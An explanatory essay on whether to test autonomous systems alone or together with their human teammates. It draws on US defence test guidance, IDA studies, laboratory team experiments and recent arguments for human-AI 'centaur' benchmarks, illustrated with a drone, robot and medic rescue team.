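# Testing human-autonomy teams rather than autonomous systems alone

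## What a human-autonomy team is and how such systems are tested

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that pursue the same goal, each affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. Examples include two people and a software pilot flying a reconnaissance drone together, and a rescuer and a robot searching a collapsed building. Testers can run the machine without the people who will work with it and score what it does (a standalone test), or have the people and the machine do the task together and score the joint result (a team test). Military testers, human-factors researchers (who study how human abilities and limits interact with the rest of a system) and people who evaluate AI models all have to decide how much they can conclude from each kind of test.

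The choice between testing a machine alone and testing it with its human team mattered less when every machine had an operator. A pilot or driver watched the conditions and adjusted the machine to suit them, so testers could learn most of what they needed by measuring the machine and then measuring trained people using it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the absence of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge of testing autonomy. The machine itself has to run what military writers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), so testers have to examine judgement that a person used to exercise.

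The person's work also changes. Someone who once steered a vehicle may now watch a fleet and step in when something goes wrong. The Department of Defense warns that such an operator's mental load can shift dramatically, and that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. It also concedes that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature.

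### Automation, autonomy and teammates

Automation performs an assigned function, as when cruise control holds the speed the driver sets. Autonomy, as the Department of Defense uses the word, means that people delegate a whole task to a machine that can carry it out without external control. An autonomous ground vehicle, for example, receives a destination and has to keep to the road, avoid pedestrians, obey traffic signals and find a way around a closed street. The Department's glossary divides this ability into self-directedness (achieving goals) and self-sufficiency (operating independently).

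Autonomy is also distinct from artificial intelligence, which is one way to achieve it. A vehicle that ran on complex hand-written rules, without machine learning, could still count as autonomous.

An autonomous machine is not yet a teammate. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, drew that line for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. A machine used as a tool, on their account, handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only its assigned functions. People and machines form a team when they meet three conditions together:

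- They pursue the same goal.
- They affect the current state, meaning that each of them changes the problem they are working on.
- They coordinate action among themselves.

Suppose a soldier and a robot search different sections of a conflict zone for survivors. Wojton and colleagues do not count them as a team if neither adjusts to the other, even though they share a goal and both make progress. The conditions for a team describe how the human and machine work together, so a fairly simple machine can meet conditions that a very capable one fails by working alone.

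Research definitions put more weight on dependence. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities. An AI system can belong to the team by taking on such a role and working interdependently with the other members. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review that found 76 empirical articles, similarly requires the autonomous agent to have some degree of self-government, a unique role or set of tasks, and interdependence with the human members. These definitions differ from IDA's in marginal cases, such as two searchers who radio each other only to avoid covering the same ground. The pair would seem to satisfy IDA's conditions, even though either searcher could finish without the other.

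Experiments in which a person takes advice from an AI model are borderline cases under all these definitions. The model may share the person's goal, but its advice has no effect until the person acts. The Department of Defense's guidance on autonomous systems does not cover such decision aids. Findings about advice can still be relevant to teams, particularly findings about when people rely on a machine, but they come from a simpler arrangement than the one IDA describes.

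### A drone, a robot and a medic

Wojton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search-and-rescue team. An autonomous drone flies over a collapsed building looking for survivors. When it finds one, it alerts a ground robot, which pulls the survivor from the rubble and carries them to a human medic. All three work to save lives, each changes the situation, and each depends on what the others pass along.

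A tester could run several different tests on this team. He might hide dummies in the rubble and count how many the drone locates, which is a standalone test of the drone. He might time the robot as it drags a known weight over broken concrete. Or he might run the whole rescue with a medic and record how many casualties were treated, how soon, and whether the worst injured were treated first. The "system under test" is whatever the test result is about. In the dummy count that is the drone, and in the full rescue it is the drone, the robot, and a medic with a certain amount of training.

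Much of the difficulty in testing a human-autonomy team lies in how its members interact. Wojton and colleagues ask how a tester should evaluate the drone's process for choosing where to search, the robot's response to an alert, or the way all three members come to favour the most seriously injured. They also identify features that tools do not have: the members' internal pictures of the world may be opaque to one another, and a machine may direct communication within the team, set its own tasks, or implicitly set a task for the human. For example, the drone does not command the medic, but the order in which it reports survivors largely determines whom the medic sees first.

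IDA's briefing states that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. This can only mean formal defence testing, because laboratories had been running experiments with such teams for years. The lack of formal testing explains why IDA drew on earlier scientific research rather than past trials for the framework of measures it then proposed.

### Developmental and operational testing

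Defence organisations divide testing by its purpose. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building the system and have time to fix them. In operational testing, representative users operate the system in realistic conditions to establish whether it is fit for use. Running the drone's camera software on recorded footage is a developmental test. Sending the drone, the robot and a working medic into a mock disaster, with dust and noise and no engineer at hand, is much closer to an operational test.

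Developmental tests have tended to examine standalone systems and operational tests to examine teams, because engineers traditionally tested components first and users worked with the assembled system late. The match is inexact, since developers sometimes bring in users early, and an operational test may examine a machine that has no human partner for most of its mission. The Department of Defense now wants these stages to overlap in one continuous process, partly because software changes often.

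It compares an AI component with an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers test the controls as a subsystem before installing them, then keep evaluating them during flight tests of the whole aircraft. For the rescue drone, the equivalent would be to test the image-recognition software, then the flying drone, then the drone working with its partners. A fault that appears only at the last step is expensive to fix because the design of the earlier parts is mostly settled by then.

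### In, on and out of the loop

Tests also have to examine different things depending on how involved a person is in the machine's decisions. The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of involvement.

| Level | What the person does | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves or rejects the system's recommendations | Whether the interface conveys the recommendation well enough for an informed decision |
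| Human on the loop | Monitors the system and intervenes when necessary | Whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively |
| Human out of the loop | Gives the system its task, then neither oversees nor intervenes | Whether the system operates reliably and decides accurately within the intent of the person who sent it |

Tests with a person in or on the loop often need a simulated or controlled environment, while a system that runs with nobody in the loop may need more realistic and dynamic scenarios.

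One machine can move between levels during a single trip. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a control room. A remote operator then guides it through a one-lane stretch and hands control back. Testers have to try both handovers and find out what the vehicle does if nobody answers its request for help. The National Academies call automation whose level can change during operation *adaptable* if the human changes the level and *adaptive* if the system changes it automatically, for instance in response to the human's performance.

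A person's place in the loop does not determine whether there is a team. The Department's glossary uses the operator of a remotely piloted vehicle as an example of a human in the loop, but that vehicle may be only a tool under IDA's conditions. The medic has no part in the drone's decisions about where to fly and is still its teammate. The levels describe who controls a particular decision, so a tester of the rescue team would have to ask about each decision separately.

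A formal place in the loop also does not guarantee that an operator has any influence. The Department of Defense points out that in missile defence, an operator may have too little time to apply judgement before responding to an incoming munition. The operator may then trust the system blindly, or refuse to trust it at all.

### Awareness, workload and trust

Three terms for the condition of the people in a team recur throughout the literature.

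*Situation awareness*, as Endsley defined it in 1995, is a person's perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. For the medic, it would include knowing that the robot is carrying a casualty, that the casualty is bleeding heavily, and that they will arrive in about two minutes.

*Workload* is the share of a person's physical or mental resources that a task demands. Testers usually ask people to rate their own workload, most often with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six subscales.

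Wojton and colleagues, following Lee and See, define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the machine's reliability in the case at hand. If the drone finds nearly everyone in open rubble but misses many people under concrete slabs, a medic with calibrated trust accepts its "all clear" over the rubble and asks for a second search of the slabs. Either trusting or doubting the drone everywhere would be poor calibration. The Department of Defense distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively.

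### Simulated tasks and hidden operators

Full rescues are expensive to stage and hard to repeat. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from simulated task environments, which are laboratory versions of real team tasks. In these, researchers can control the conditions and give every team the same problem. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cooke (2019) described several that she and her colleagues use at Arizona State University.

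The most developed of them simulates the ground station of a reconnaissance drone. A navigator plans the route between targets, a pilot controls airspeed, heading and altitude, and a photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. They communicate by headset or text chat during 40-minute missions. Nobody can do the job alone, because at each target the navigator has to send the pilot information such as speed and altitude limits, the pilot and photographer have to negotiate how to fly the approach, and the photographer then has to report that the picture is good and the aircraft can move on. Researchers can log the time of every message and count the targets the team photographs correctly.

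Another of these environments, similar to the rescue example, is a collapsed building that the researchers made in the video game Minecraft. A robot searches inside for victims and exchanges text messages with a human rescuer outside, who has the map. The pair have to find and mark the victims who need immediate help, along with any changes to the structure. Cooke and her colleagues varied the kind of explanation the robot gave and measured situation awareness, trust, workload and performance.

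The robot in that experiment was really a person. In this "Wizard of Oz" method, a hidden experimenter plays the machine, usually from a script. Researchers can then study a teammate that nobody has built yet and use what they learn about teamwork to guide its design. They can also control how and when the teammate fails, because waiting for a real system to fail in the same ways for every team would be impractical. In a later drone study, an experienced experimenter posed as a software pilot and failed in specific ways at planned moments. Cooke separated failures of automation, such as a faulty display, from failures of autonomy, in which the supposed software pilot did not comprehend a message. In a simulated attack, the pilot gave appropriate feedback while flying into the wrong area.

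The main limitation is that a person imitating a machine may not behave as the finished machine will. Cooke's group had a real software pilot, a large model built in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. They ran 30 teams: ten with the software pilot, ten with a volunteer as pilot, and ten with an experienced experimenter as pilot, who used a script to keep information moving around the team. The software pilot sent fewer status updates and asked fewer questions than the human pilots, and its teams had to repeat requests for information more often. Teams with the software pilot scored about as well overall as teams with a volunteer, but worse than teams with the experimenter.

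Some of the gap in scores must come from expertise, since Cooke notes that the software had less of it than the experimenter. Expertise explains the difference in communication less easily, because the volunteers' messages also differed from the software's. The software's communication habits were those of one cognitive model from the 2010s. A pilot built on a current language model would have different habits, and an experimenter playing that pilot would still have to guess them. A Wizard of Oz study is therefore good evidence of how people respond to a particular behaviour in a partner, but weaker evidence of how well they will perform with the actual machine, unless the script copies that machine's recorded behaviour, including its lapses.

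## The case for testing the team as one system

A standalone test of Cooke's software pilot could measure how precisely it held its altitude. The test would not reveal that human teammates had to ask the pilot repeatedly for information, because it would include no teammates. People who favour team tests argue that many important faults, like this one, appear only when the members work together.

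### The argument from interaction

Wojton and colleagues applied this argument to defence in a briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office, though the views are their own, not official policy. They first concede that existing methods work well for people who use tools.

Teammates are harder to test because each one's response changes what the other has to deal with. Suppose the drone in the rescue team can report a survivor in three ways and the medic can react in four. Separate tests would cover seven behaviours. Together, the two can produce 12 combinations in one exchange and 144 in two, and some of these may go badly even though each behaviour looked acceptable by itself. Wojton and colleagues describe this growth when they write that interaction "increases the problem space". They add that it gives the team new vulnerabilities and more points of failure.

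One of their examples is the electrical power a machine's sensors use while it searches for survivors. A standalone test would treat this as a limit on how long the machine can run, but in a team it also affects whether the machine is available when a partner needs help.

They conclude from this that "you cannot predict team performance from your knowledge of the individual team agents." The briefing cites earlier work in support but presents no data of its own. Taken literally, "cannot" is too strong, because a tester who knew how each member responded to everything the other might do could work out the joint result, or at least simulate it. But to find out how a medic responds to the drone's alerts, the tester has to give a medic those alerts, which is already a step towards a team test. The more defensible claim is that separate scores leave out information needed for a prediction. How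 much this matters will vary by team, and only a comparison of separate and joint scores can show it.

Wojton and colleagues argue that testers who record only a team's mission outcomes, such as the number of casualties treated in the first hour, will not find its weaknesses, because the team may succeed even when the human or the machine performs poorly. Suppose the drone misses people under concrete slabs and the medic, who has noticed this, checks the slabs herself. Everyone gets out, so the team gets full marks. On a day with twice as many casualties, she would have no time to check, and people the drone missed would die.

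They therefore want testers to measure the human, the machine and the team, rather than replace tests of the members with a single team score. Testers would look at what the team can do when it arrives at the test, how its members work together during the mission, and what results. They also ask for matching measures of the human and the machine, so a tester who examines the medic's attention and judgement should also examine how the robot processes information and makes decisions. They claim that this would show whether a team is effective in general, a much larger claim than the one about hidden weaknesses.

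### What US defence documents require

The Department of Defense has made part of this view official procedure in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing and live-fire testing (of lethality and the ability to survive attack) for autonomous systems and systems that contain AI. Testers may examine an AI model on its own to evaluate how it learns, but once developers have integrated it into a larger system, testers must evaluate its interaction with the other components, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. Each programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming.

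The manual lists eight things testers must evaluate for human-machine integration. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the rescue team.

| What testers evaluate | In the rescue team |
|---|---|
| The system's tasks, how it should do them, and what might prevent it | Who finds, carries and treats casualties, and what happens if the radio fails |
| Usability | Whether the medic can read the robot's display in heavy dust |
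| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time, and how much work the system can handle | How many survivors the drone finds, and how many alerts the robot can queue |
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance | Whether the medic can tell where the robot will go next when its map is wrong |
| Confidence between user and system | Whether the medic accepts an "all clear" from the drone, and can see the reason for it |
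| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Whether the medic notices the robot passing a badly injured casualty, and redirects it |
| Instructions and resources for users | Whether the manual explains how to restart a stalled robot |
| Effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming | Whether the team treats the worst injured first, and in time |

The first item describes the system as "including the human", so the person is part of the system under test. Testers could settle the third item using the machine alone, and could do much of the work on the first at a desk. Most of the others need users, but a usability trial with one person and one machine might be enough. Only the last item clearly requires a result that people and machines produce together, and the manual gives it a single line with no measure or pass mark. A programme could therefore work carefully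 through most of the list and still learn little about the team.

In the third item, "workload" means the amount of work the machine can handle, not the mental demand on a person. Elsewhere, the manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

A more serious limit is the manual's scope. It concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) because the Department of Defense considers this the most mature area for its test procedures. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), generative AI or other advanced types until suitable procedures mature. The manual would probably cover the drone's software for recognising survivors, but it would not cover a search strategy that the drone had learned by trial and error, or a language model that let the robot discuss priorities with the medic. The search strategy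 and language model would make the machines behave most like teammates, so the manual lacks procedures where the argument from interaction is strongest.

The Department had not closed this gap by July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under its newer name, the Department of War, still showed the manual with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no numbered change.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives developers advice and states that it is not a directive. Its section on human-autonomy teaming recommends that testers do more than confirm that a system is safe, reliable and usable and give users questionnaires about it. They also need to understand how the team is organised, how it works, and how its members depend on one another in different missions and social settings.

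The guidebook then explains why this is hard to do:

- Developers often build autonomous systems without robust internal rules for sharing authority, responsibility and accountability with human teammates.
- The armed forces have few experienced operators and no past battles from which to work out how such teams should fight.
- An autonomous system may behave differently from one scenario to the next, which makes its interactions with people inconsistent too.
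- Errors can pass from one member to another, so the cause of a failure may be far from the place where it shows.
- Test instruments often give an unclear picture of the machine's status, priorities and actions, which makes it hard to compare how rival designs divide work between human and machine.

Current assessment methods also rely on what the guidebook calls "single-use test cases". These do not account for people and machines acting as partners, and they do not settle how to measure a team's effectiveness. The phrase suggests tests written for one system and one occasion. If so, one rescue team's results would be hard to compare with another's, and each new programme would have to write its own tests.

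The guidebook also lists what may go wrong if testers neglect teaming. People may expect too much or too little of the machine. Designers may arrange the flow of data around the machine's needs and overload the person at a critical moment. The machine may fail to anticipate its human teammates' actions. Planners who do not understand how the machine and the human each fail may give one of them the wrong tasks. A standalone test could miss several of these faults because they are mismatches between a human and a machine that each perform as intended.

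The manual requires testers to evaluate the team, but the guidebook, published nine months later, acknowledges that the Department's measures for doing so are immature. The requirement is good evidence that the Department accepts the argument from interaction, but not that team tests, as programmes now run them, find the predicted faults.

### The same argument about AI benchmarks

Researchers who evaluate AI models have reached a similar position. They mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and a model usually answers the questions on its own. But Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argued in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that the field should make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together.

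*AI should not be an imitation game*, a project web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes how to evaluate a person and a model as a team. The designers must specify who takes part and what training they may have, the interface (what the person and the model can each see and do), and the scoring rule, including any limits on time and computation. They may also keep transcripts of the interaction to help find out why a team failed.

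The project expresses the result as a production function, a device that economists use to relate output to labour and capital:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

Here *Y* is the score of the person and the model together, *K* is the model's budget of computation or tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes), and *L* is minutes of human time. Each model has its own function *f*. Setting *L* to zero gives the score of the model alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone. Invented scores for two models show why the comparison might matter.

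| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, one hour | 60 | 60 |
| Model alone | 70 | 78 |
| Person and model together, one hour | 85 | 80 |
| What the model adds to the person | 25 | 20 |
| What the person adds to the model | 15 | 2 |

A buyer whose staff will work with the model should prefer Model A, even though an ordinary benchmark would rank Model B first. Evaluators can also use the function to estimate how much one more minute of human time, or one more token, would add to the score. With Model B, the person's hour adds two points, so she might do better to spend it on something else.

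This method measures only the time and computation that go into the collaboration and the score that results. Wojton and colleagues would object that such a score can hide a weak team member. The transcripts could help reveal one, but they are the optional part of the design.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) makes a related case. It argues that tests of a model alone seldom measure whether its explanations help a user find mistakes, or whether it adapts to what the user knows and wants. These tests mostly reward confident answers, although a good partner will sometimes say that it is unsure or ask what the user meant. Few of them give developers any reason to build models that people learn from. The paper also cites experimental work in which making a model more accurate made the team's results less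 valuable.

Their other example comes from safety testing, where some evaluators already study how much a model could help a person design a biological weapon or spread misinformation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these studies in effect test a human-AI team with a harmful goal, and that examining only the AI would greatly underestimate the risk. The example is useful because these evaluators have no particular attachment to collaboration and include a person because the danger they want to measure involves one.

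They want to keep standalone tests, which in their view answer a different question and belong in a tiered evaluation scheme. They object that researchers often treat that question as the only one worth asking.

The benchmark argument applies more broadly than IDA's because it also covers people who edit a model's draft or take its advice. Even in these simpler arrangements, a score for the model alone doesn't measure the interaction.

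### Validity and replacement

Both position papers combine two claims that need separate support. The first is that a model's solo score is a poor guide to how well people will do with it. This is a claim about validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The second is that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, so benchmarks that compare a lone model with a lone human encourage them to build replacements for people.

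An economic argument supports the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research that divides technologies into complements and substitutes. Complements make workers more productive, create new tasks and can raise wages, while substitutes can displace workers and widen inequality. If benchmarks push developers towards substitutes, the choice of test can affect wages and inequality. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the cooperative abilities that team tests would encourage in models than on keeping human labour relevant in the economy, which they describe as Haupt and Brynjolfsson's main concern.

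Either claim could be true without the other. If researchers found that solo scores ranked models in the same order as team scores, the validity claim would be much weaker, but developers might still be aiming at machines that work without people. If customers rather than benchmarks determined what AI companies build, the claim about direction would fail, but an employer could still misjudge from a solo score how her staff would perform with the model.

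The evidence for the claim about direction is weaker. Benchmarks plausibly influence research, since scientists compete on them and companies advertise the results. But the claim that benchmark design leads to the replacement of workers rests mostly on argument. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economic models seldom examine mechanisms as small as leaderboards and publication norms. They also cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies how people use the company's models. The share of tasks it classed as augmenting people rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% in the 2026 edition, while solo benchmarks were, by their own account, still dominant. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the figures cover one company's users and reveal little about what developers were trying to build, but it does show that people can use models collaboratively whatever the benchmarks reward.

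Team tests may not protect human work, either. A centaur evaluation measures the value of an extra minute of human time. If that value is close to zero, as with Model B, a manager may see this as a reason to remove the person.

A defence tester can leave the second claim aside, because the people who plan the programme decide whether a medic should work with the robot. Once they have decided, the tester needs to know how the medic and the robot will perform together, and only the validity claim is relevant to that.

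### Building a team benchmark

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software engineering, where results are fairly objective and the work leaves detailed logs. The experiment would compare four ways of fixing real faults from public software projects: a person alone, an AI system alone, a person and an AI system working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many faults each group fixed, the quality of the code, the time taken, and whether people were right when they accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions. The human participants would also solve problems unaided before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything.

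The design is a proposal, and different kinds of collaboration would need different measures. When an AI advises people, Kulveit and colleagues would give priority to how well people's reliance matches the AI's accuracy and how well they decide when to override it. When a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, the researchers would look first at how many errors the person catches and how long she can stay attentive.

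They also consider the objection that specialists in human-computer interaction already have methods for this. Those specialists have sound measures of trust, mental load and shared awareness, but the measures depend on surveys, trained observers or people describing their thoughts aloud, none of which would work on a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Researchers would need substitutes that a computer could extract from logs, and would have to check that each one measured what they thought it did before developers began to optimise for it.

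Simulated people are another possible shortcut. *CentaurBench* scores models on seven tasks drawn from real work, both on doing each task themselves and on helping another agent do it. The helper writes advice, which a standard, weaker AI model uses to produce the finished work. This measures assistance cheaply and repeatably, but the weaker model is not a person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably understate human biases, fatigue, emotions and variety, and would use them mainly for early screening. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise says that no widely trusted simulator avoids a large gap between simulation and reality. The lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

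Tests with real participants are also harder to compare because people differ in their skill at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues single out this skill as a particularly important confounding variable, meaning one that can distort a comparison if it isn't accounted for. If experienced users test one model and beginners test another, the difference in scores may have little to do with the models. Researchers can reduce the problem by having the same people work with both models, or by measuring their skill beforehand. Even then, the scores reflect how the models perform when used by people with that level of skill.

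## The case for testing the machine by itself

If differences in users' skill can distort a comparison between two AI models, one remedy is to test the models without users. This is one of the practical arguments for standalone tests, and people who want more team tests concede several of these arguments before responding to them.

### Cost and repeatability

Kulveit and colleagues give cost as one reason solo benchmarks dominate AI research. Researchers can rerun a fixed set of questions whenever a model changes. To test the model with people, they must get approval from an ethics board, recruit and coordinate participants, and measure what they do. A developer who produces a new version every few days cannot wait for that. Similarly, the Department of Defense says military testers can extend measures of human performance to several systems working together, but only with a great deal of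 time and resources.

Standalone tests are also easier to repeat. A drone can search the same rubble for the same dummies fifty times, but a medic who repeated the rescue that often would remember where the dummies were, get used to the drone's reports, and tire. The tester could bring in new medics or rearrange the building, but those changes would cause some of the variation in the results.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a trained neural network controller typically gives the same output for the same input. An engineer can therefore change one thing, rerun the test, and attribute any difference to the change. This works less well for a machine that keeps learning in use, because each result describes the machine only as it was when tested.

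Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers could share the cost of team tests by building common platforms and crowdsourcing participants. They point to LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by crowdsourced human judgements, and to the market for clinical trial participants. Neither precedent is a close match. LMArena's volunteers compare answers rather than do a job with the model, and a military programme could not crowdsource trained medics. Drug companies pay for recruitment because they need trials to sell a drug, whereas AI developers don't need a leaderboard to sell their models.

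They also suggest measuring how well a model adapts to different users, which would make variation among users part of the test. But a tester who wants to know whether a software update improved the drone would still have to separate the update's effect from differences between medics.

### Coverage

An autonomous system may have to work in an enormous number of situations. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, such as wind and visibility, eight that describe terrain, and seven kinds of background clutter, including pedestrians and wildlife. Suppose each of these 25 factors had only three settings. The number of combinations would be:

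3²⁵ ≈ 847 billion

The Department's estimate, which also includes adversaries, teammates, distances and timing, is "billions to trillions". A computer that completed a thousand simulated flights a second would need almost 27 years to try all 847 billion combinations, so testers have to choose a sample in either kind of test. They can test a much larger sample when the machine runs alone in simulation. In a satellite project that Hobbs and colleagues describe, engineers ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, but only ten with the flight processor connected and eight with more of the flight hardware.

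However, the Department's list of factors also contains the main objection to this argument. Teammates can vary in number, role and how they communicate, but a standalone test has no human teammates. A million flights without a medic might show that the drone misses people in fog, but not whether a medic would notice that the drone's reports had become unreliable.

A better argument for standalone tests is that they can help testers understand why a machine acts as it does. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA study, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue that testers cannot predict how a system will perform in untested conditions unless they know what causes its decisions. Engineers can build a machine that records how it represents the situation and why it chose an action. A medic cannot give as complete a record, because people are not aware of everything that influences their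 decisions. This advantage is smaller for machine-learning components whose reasoning even their developers cannot follow.

### Finding the fault

When a team fails, testers need to know what to repair. Suppose the robot drives past a casualty. It may have made a bad decision, or it may have assumed the medic would handle that casualty. Porter and colleagues warn that testers can't tell such explanations apart without either a machine designed to explain its choices or an enormous amount of analysis afterwards. If the robot also drives past a dummy when no medic is present, testers can rule out the second explanation.

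A team's success can be equally hard to interpret, because it can hide a weak member or make a useful one look weak. For example, a robot that carries few casualties may still be the reason the medic can treat so many. Porter and colleagues compare such a member to a point guard in basketball, who may score little but create chances for teammates.

They suggest adapting methods from sports statistics and game theory, including the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among the members of a team. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. For one person and one machine, the formula is:

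machine's share = ½ × [machine alone + (both together − person alone)]

In the earlier invented scores for Model A, the person scores 60 alone, the model scores 70 alone, and the two score 85 together. The model's share of the credit is 47.5 and the person's is 37.5. The calculation requires the model's solo score, so testers who want to divide the credit this way must also test the model alone.

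The formula is less useful when neither member can do the task alone. If the person and the machine both score zero by themselves, the formula gives each half of the joint score, however badly one of them performed. Porter and colleagues expect these methods to need more research before military testers can use them.

Better team tests would remove some of the confusion about faults. According to Porter and colleagues, military testers make little or no effort to control which operators take part in which runs. They recommend testing the same machine with people who differ in relevant ways, in scenarios that are as similar as possible. If the robot drives past the casualty no matter who the medic is, the fault is probably in the robot. But testing two versions of the robot with six medics in four scenarios would take 48 runs, all with real people, which strengthens the argument about cost.

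### Machines with nobody in the loop

For machines that work without a person, a standalone test may be the most realistic one available. As machines improve, more of them may gain little from a human partner, although experiments would have to show whether people raise or lower a capable machine's score. Kulveit and colleagues agree that a driverless car needs thorough testing by itself. They add that human drivers share the road with it, operators monitor the fleet, and in some cars the driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits.

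Porter and colleagues similarly point out that even a fully autonomous system gets its orders from somebody. They would test whether operators find it easy to give an order, how often the system starts a task the operator didn't intend, and whether operators can tell what it is doing. Many systems that need these tests would not count as teammates under IDA's conditions, so the argument supports testing with users more than it supports team tests in the strict sense.

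Greater autonomy can also make the remaining human job harder. A person who watches a reliable machine for hours becomes bored or complacent, and may not be ready when it fails. Complacency takes time to develop, so a short test with new operators is unlikely to detect it. Porter and colleagues recommend that units use such a system for a long time before the formal test. They also advise "extreme skepticism" when a programme proposes human oversight as a remedy for a known flaw in the machine. A machine whose safety depends on someone who rarely has to act may need a longer test with people than one that keeps its operator busy.

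### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some critics object to treating machines as teammates at all. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, expects future technologies to be "supertools and active appliances" more often than teammates, partners or collaborators. He is a computer scientist who has argued since the 1990s for software that people understand and control.

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates because they are never legally or morally responsible for what they do. He also thinks the word encourages designers to copy human abilities instead of using what computers do well. In one of his examples, designers had a rescue robot send its operator text descriptions of the camera's view, when a photograph would have conveyed more detail in less time. The robot in Cooke's Minecraft building also communicated by text,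 so a test of that team would partly measure the effects of a design choice that Shneiderman would reject.

He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to computers and wrote, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it cannot. Researchers could check this in a team test by giving two groups the same robot and calling it a teammate in only one.

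Porter and colleagues avoid much of this objection by using the same three conditions for a team as Wojton and colleagues. They require the machine to take its partner's actions into account, but not to be conscious of its partner. Their example is OpenAI Five, a group of AI players for the video game Dota 2, which learned to coordinate without being explicitly trained to. A robot could be a teammate in this sense without being responsible for anything.

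Porter and colleagues agree with Shneiderman that most current systems are tools. They imagine an uncrewed aircraft that flies in formation with a human pilot, attacks the targets the pilot chooses and warns of threats. They class it as a tool because it pursues only its assigned tasks, and compare it to a tethered glider carrying extra weapons. Testers can therefore concentrate on how well it does those tasks. If it were a true teammate, testers would also have to check whether it chose the right task in response to the pilot's decisions throughout the mission.

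A programme could therefore avoid a lot of testing by classifying its aircraft as a tool. Porter and colleagues thought effective true teaming was a long way off for defence, but they wrote in 2020, before today's language models. Programmes now need to check the classification against what the machine does.

Other researchers keep the comparison with human teams because it gives them something to measure. You and Robert, of the University of Michigan, base their framework for human-robot teams on an existing model of human teamwork, in which a team's inputs affect its internal processes and those processes affect its outputs, which become inputs to the next round. Researchers can evidently study robots in teams without wanting them to resemble people, since Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert, the second author, among others, for warnings that human-like robots can cause emotional attachment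 and false expectations of responsibility.

Calling a machine a tool does not justify testing it alone. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says the right first question is how useful and interpretable a system is for its users. Shneiderman relies on usability studies, observation and case studies that follow people at work for weeks. Although he rejects the word "teammate", his methods are closer to team tests than to benchmarks of the machine alone.

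### Testing in stages

Kulveit and colleagues try to reconcile the two approaches by dividing evaluation into three tiers. The last column applies their scheme to the rescue drone.

| Tier | Purpose | For the rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone benchmark | Fast, cheap screening of basic abilities | Count the dummies it finds |
| Surrogate for a team test | Quick improvement of how the machine works with people, at moderate cost | Send its alerts to a simulated medic |
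| Team test with real participants | Slower, more expensive assessment before deployment, or a baseline in a new field | Run the full rescue with working medics |

The second tier has the same weaknesses as the simulated people it uses. A simulated medic might read the drone's three-hundredth alert as carefully as its first, but a real medic would be tired and might have started ignoring alerts after several false alarms. Designers who relied on the simulation could choose an alert system that works only for a rested, patient user.

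Porter and colleagues argue that real people must make the human decisions in a simulation until someone has validated a model that can make the same decisions. By then, they say, "we would have already solved the AI challenge." That standard is too high for most tests, since a simulated medic only has to reproduce the choices that matter in one kind of rescue. But researchers would need records of real medics working with the drone to show that it does this. A major change to the drone might also change how medics behave, so researchers would then have to check the simulation again. The second tier can reduce the number of tests with real people, but it isn't credible without some of them.

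Hobbs and colleagues describe a more detailed set of stages for spacecraft, intended to close what they call a "trust gap." Autonomous systems have had too little testing for people to trust them, and people do not trust them enough to allow extensive testing. Engineers therefore add realism gradually. They test the software first with a simulated spacecraft, then on the real flight processor, and then with physical components such as the control board. They may also use robots to imitate a satellite's motion in a laboratory before testing the software in orbit. At every stage, the real or simulated spacecraft responds to the software's decisions, so engineers can see how one decision affects the next.

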